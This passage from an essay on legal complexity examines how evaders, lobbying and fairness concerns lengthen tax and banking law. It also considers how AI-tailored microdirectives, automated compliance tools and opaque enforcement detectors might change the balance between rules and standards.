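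Kaplow also thinks that complexity may be unavoidable when people devise elaborate schemes to get around simple tax laws. A detailed rule could even save money if it discourages schemes that would have cost more to design than the rule costs to learn. But this argument has limits in tax, where people report their own conduct to the authorities. Kaplow (1995) considers such self-reporting in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, and he explains in his later survey that extra detail may lead some people to study the law only to decide what to report, without changing what they do.

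### How much of the growth comes from evaders?

The contest most clearly makes rules more complex when legislators write a provision to stop a particular scheme. For example, they limited deductions for conservation easements in direct response to promoters. The limit has three exceptions to spare honest owners, though lobbying may have shaped them too, so one rule against gaming led to three more provisions with other purposes.

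Much of the law has little to do with evaders. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020), Daniel Martin Katz, Corinna Coupette and colleagues found that federal statutes in the United States and Germany grew considerably over about 25 years, both in length and in the links between provisions. They attributed the growth mainly to the expansion of the welfare state and of the taxation that supports it. Some of that growth may still be a response to gaming, since benefit and tax laws both contain provisions against abuse.

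Tax codes also grow because governments use them for other purposes. Tax Notes gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, which relies on the IRS because the agency knows people's incomes.

Fairness also makes rules more detailed. Yew and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act adjusts some duties to the size of the firm to avoid overburdening small companies. Gaming didn't cause these provisions, but firms can exploit them. They can also exploit the Act's exemptions for open-source models and scientific research.

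Of the causes of complex rules, lobbying is the hardest to separate from gaming. Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, treats both as part of the same resistance to regulation, because a bank can ask for a loophole instead of searching for one. A long exception in a financial law may have come from a lobbyist, a fair complaint or both. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has 848 pages, while the Glass-Steagall Act, the main US banking law of the 1930s, had 37. Haldane and Madouros report that by July 2012 regulators had completed a third of the detailed rules Dodd-Frank required, and that these took up another 8,843 pages. These page counts don't show how much of the text each cause produced.

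The evidence supports a limited version of Kane's view. Gaming has clearly made some rules more complex, especially in tax and banking, where people profit directly from loopholes. It probably isn't the main reason the law as a whole has grown.

### Rules that machines tailor to each case

AI could change this by making detailed rules much easier to write and follow. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that legislators would set a general goal and machines would turn it into "microdirectives", specific instructions for each situation. For example, a law might require drivers to keep the risk of an accident low. A system in the car would calculate a speed limit from the weather, the traffic and the driver's experience, then display 42 km/h for the next stretch of road.

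A driver would get the certainty of a rule with the flexibility of a standard. The published law could be one sentence and take almost no effort to obey. But the machine might need millions of instructions to cover every case, too many for anyone to read.

People could also game the law in a new way, by changing the information the machine uses. If the speed limit depends on the condition of the tyres, drivers have a reason to claim that theirs are new. The German banks are probably the closest real test so far. Under Basel II, a model calculated the capital requirement for each loan, and the estimates became too low once lower estimates let banks hold less capital. A government could avoid part of this problem by running the model itself, but it would still need data from the people it regulates.

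### Cheaper compliance

AI can also reduce the work of obeying ordinary rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) call this automated compliance in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. AI agents could track changes in the law, translate them into company procedures, file reports and answer regulators' questions. The savings could be large. The paper cites estimates that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and that fighting financial crime costs institutions in the United States and Canada $61 billion a year.

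The law professor Paul Ohm expects compliance costs to fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of them to remain. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, replace a person where the task requires one, or shorten a six-month waiting period.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes that some laws take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition called an automatability trigger. Its example is a hypothetical law on exporting AI models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the government finds that an automated test can identify the models the law covers. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

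Even at that accuracy, about half of the test's flags would be wrong if the law covered only 10 of every 1,000 models. The proposal does require the test to explain its result clearly enough for a person to check.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms using an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume these firms had obeyed the law. They would deny this protection to firms that mislead the tool. This exception may be hard to enforce, because a firm could privately try many versions of a report, much as evaders test a detector, and submit only the one that passes.

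### Why cheap compliance could mean more rules

The cost of compliance gives legislators a reason to keep rules simple, and AI could weaken that reason. Suppose a legislature is considering a new reporting duty that would benefit the public by $5 million a year. It would apply to 100,000 firms and cost each of them $80, or $8 million in total, so the legislature rejects it. If AI cuts the cost to $20 per firm, the total falls to $2 million and the duty becomes worthwhile. The legislature may then find many others that pass the same test:

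| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of each duty to a firm | $80 | $20 |
| Total cost per firm | $800 | $1,000 |
| Total cost for a firm without AI | $800 | $4,000 |
| Possible pairs of duties | 45 | 1,225 |

Each duty costs less, but firms pay more in total, and a firm that can't use the AI tools pays five times as much as before. Kaplow's reasoning suggests this can still be an improvement. If each of the 40 new duties brings $5 million in benefits and costs $2 million, the public gains a net $120 million a year. He argues that lower information costs make detailed rules more valuable, so some growth in the rules would be a sensible response to AI.

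The calculation leaves out gaps that arise when duties interact. If one in 50 pairs of duties has an unintended effect, the number of such flaws rises from about 1 to about 25, and evaders can use AI to look for them. Whether the extra detail is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly legislators can fix the flaws that evaders find.

AI could also make standards more attractive. In the earlier comparison, a rule was cheaper than a standard if more than 474 firms needed an answer. If AI cuts the cost of looking up a rule and of getting legal advice by 90%, that threshold rises to about 4,700, because uncertainty costs each firm less. If AI also cuts the cost of writing both kinds of law by 90%, the threshold returns to 474. So AI doesn't clearly favour either form. A regulator might use AI to find a simpler rule, since O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to let agencies draft and compare many more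 versions than their staff could.

### Complexity that nobody can read

The published law can also stay short while detectors become more complex. The US ban on spoofing is brief, but the programs used to enforce it may weigh many features of a trader's behaviour. Spam filters grew from short word lists into large models without much change in the law. Someone who wants to send a lawful advertisement can read the relevant statute but not the filter that determines whether anyone sees the message.

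This kind of complexity is hard to control. Legislators don't vote on it, and counting the pages of the law doesn't measure it. The engineers who train a model may not be able to explain what it flags. Honest people then have to guess what will get them flagged, and some will avoid lawful conduct to be safe.

Secrecy also makes the detector harder to game. An evader can search a published rule for gaps without alerting anyone, but has to test a secret detector to find its gaps, and risks being noticed. Moving detail out of the law could therefore help enforcers but make the system harder for everyone else to understand.

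### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure the effect of gaming by classifying new provisions according to purpose. They would need committee reports, lobbying records and the dates when schemes became known. If Kane is right, provisions in tax and banking should multiply soon after evaders find a gap, and faster than in areas where nobody profits from gaps. If new subjects and fairness matter more than gaming, the law should grow at a similar rate whether or not anyone has exploited its gaps.

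Researchers could test Weisbach's view by comparing countries that have adopted a broad anti-avoidance standard with similar countries that have not. If the view is right, legislators in the first group should add fewer specific anti-avoidance provisions after adopting the standard. Researchers would also have to count court decisions and pages of guidance, and measure spending on tax advice. If increases in these offset the reduction in statutory complexity, the standard has moved complexity out of the statutes without reducing the total.

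Researchers could test Kaplow's view on a rule that distinguishes between harmful and harmless versions of the same activity. The rule's detail works as intended if firms that cause more harm change their conduct and the others continue as before. If firms change only what they report, as the German banks seem to have done, the detail mainly helps them game the rule.

If O'Keefe and Frazier are right about automated compliance, firms with good AI tools will spend less on obeying the same rules, and their accounts should show it. The counter-argument implies that legislators will then add more rules to the statute book, fastest for tasks that AI handles well. Comparing those tasks with ones that AI can't do, such as physical inspections, would help to separate the effect of AI from the general growth of the law.

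Page counts don't measure the complexity hidden in an enforcer's detector. To test for it, the enforcer could give lawyers the published rules and a new random sample of past cases each year, and ask them to predict which cases the detector flagged. If the lawyers' predictions get worse while the text of the law stays the same, the detector has become harder to understand.
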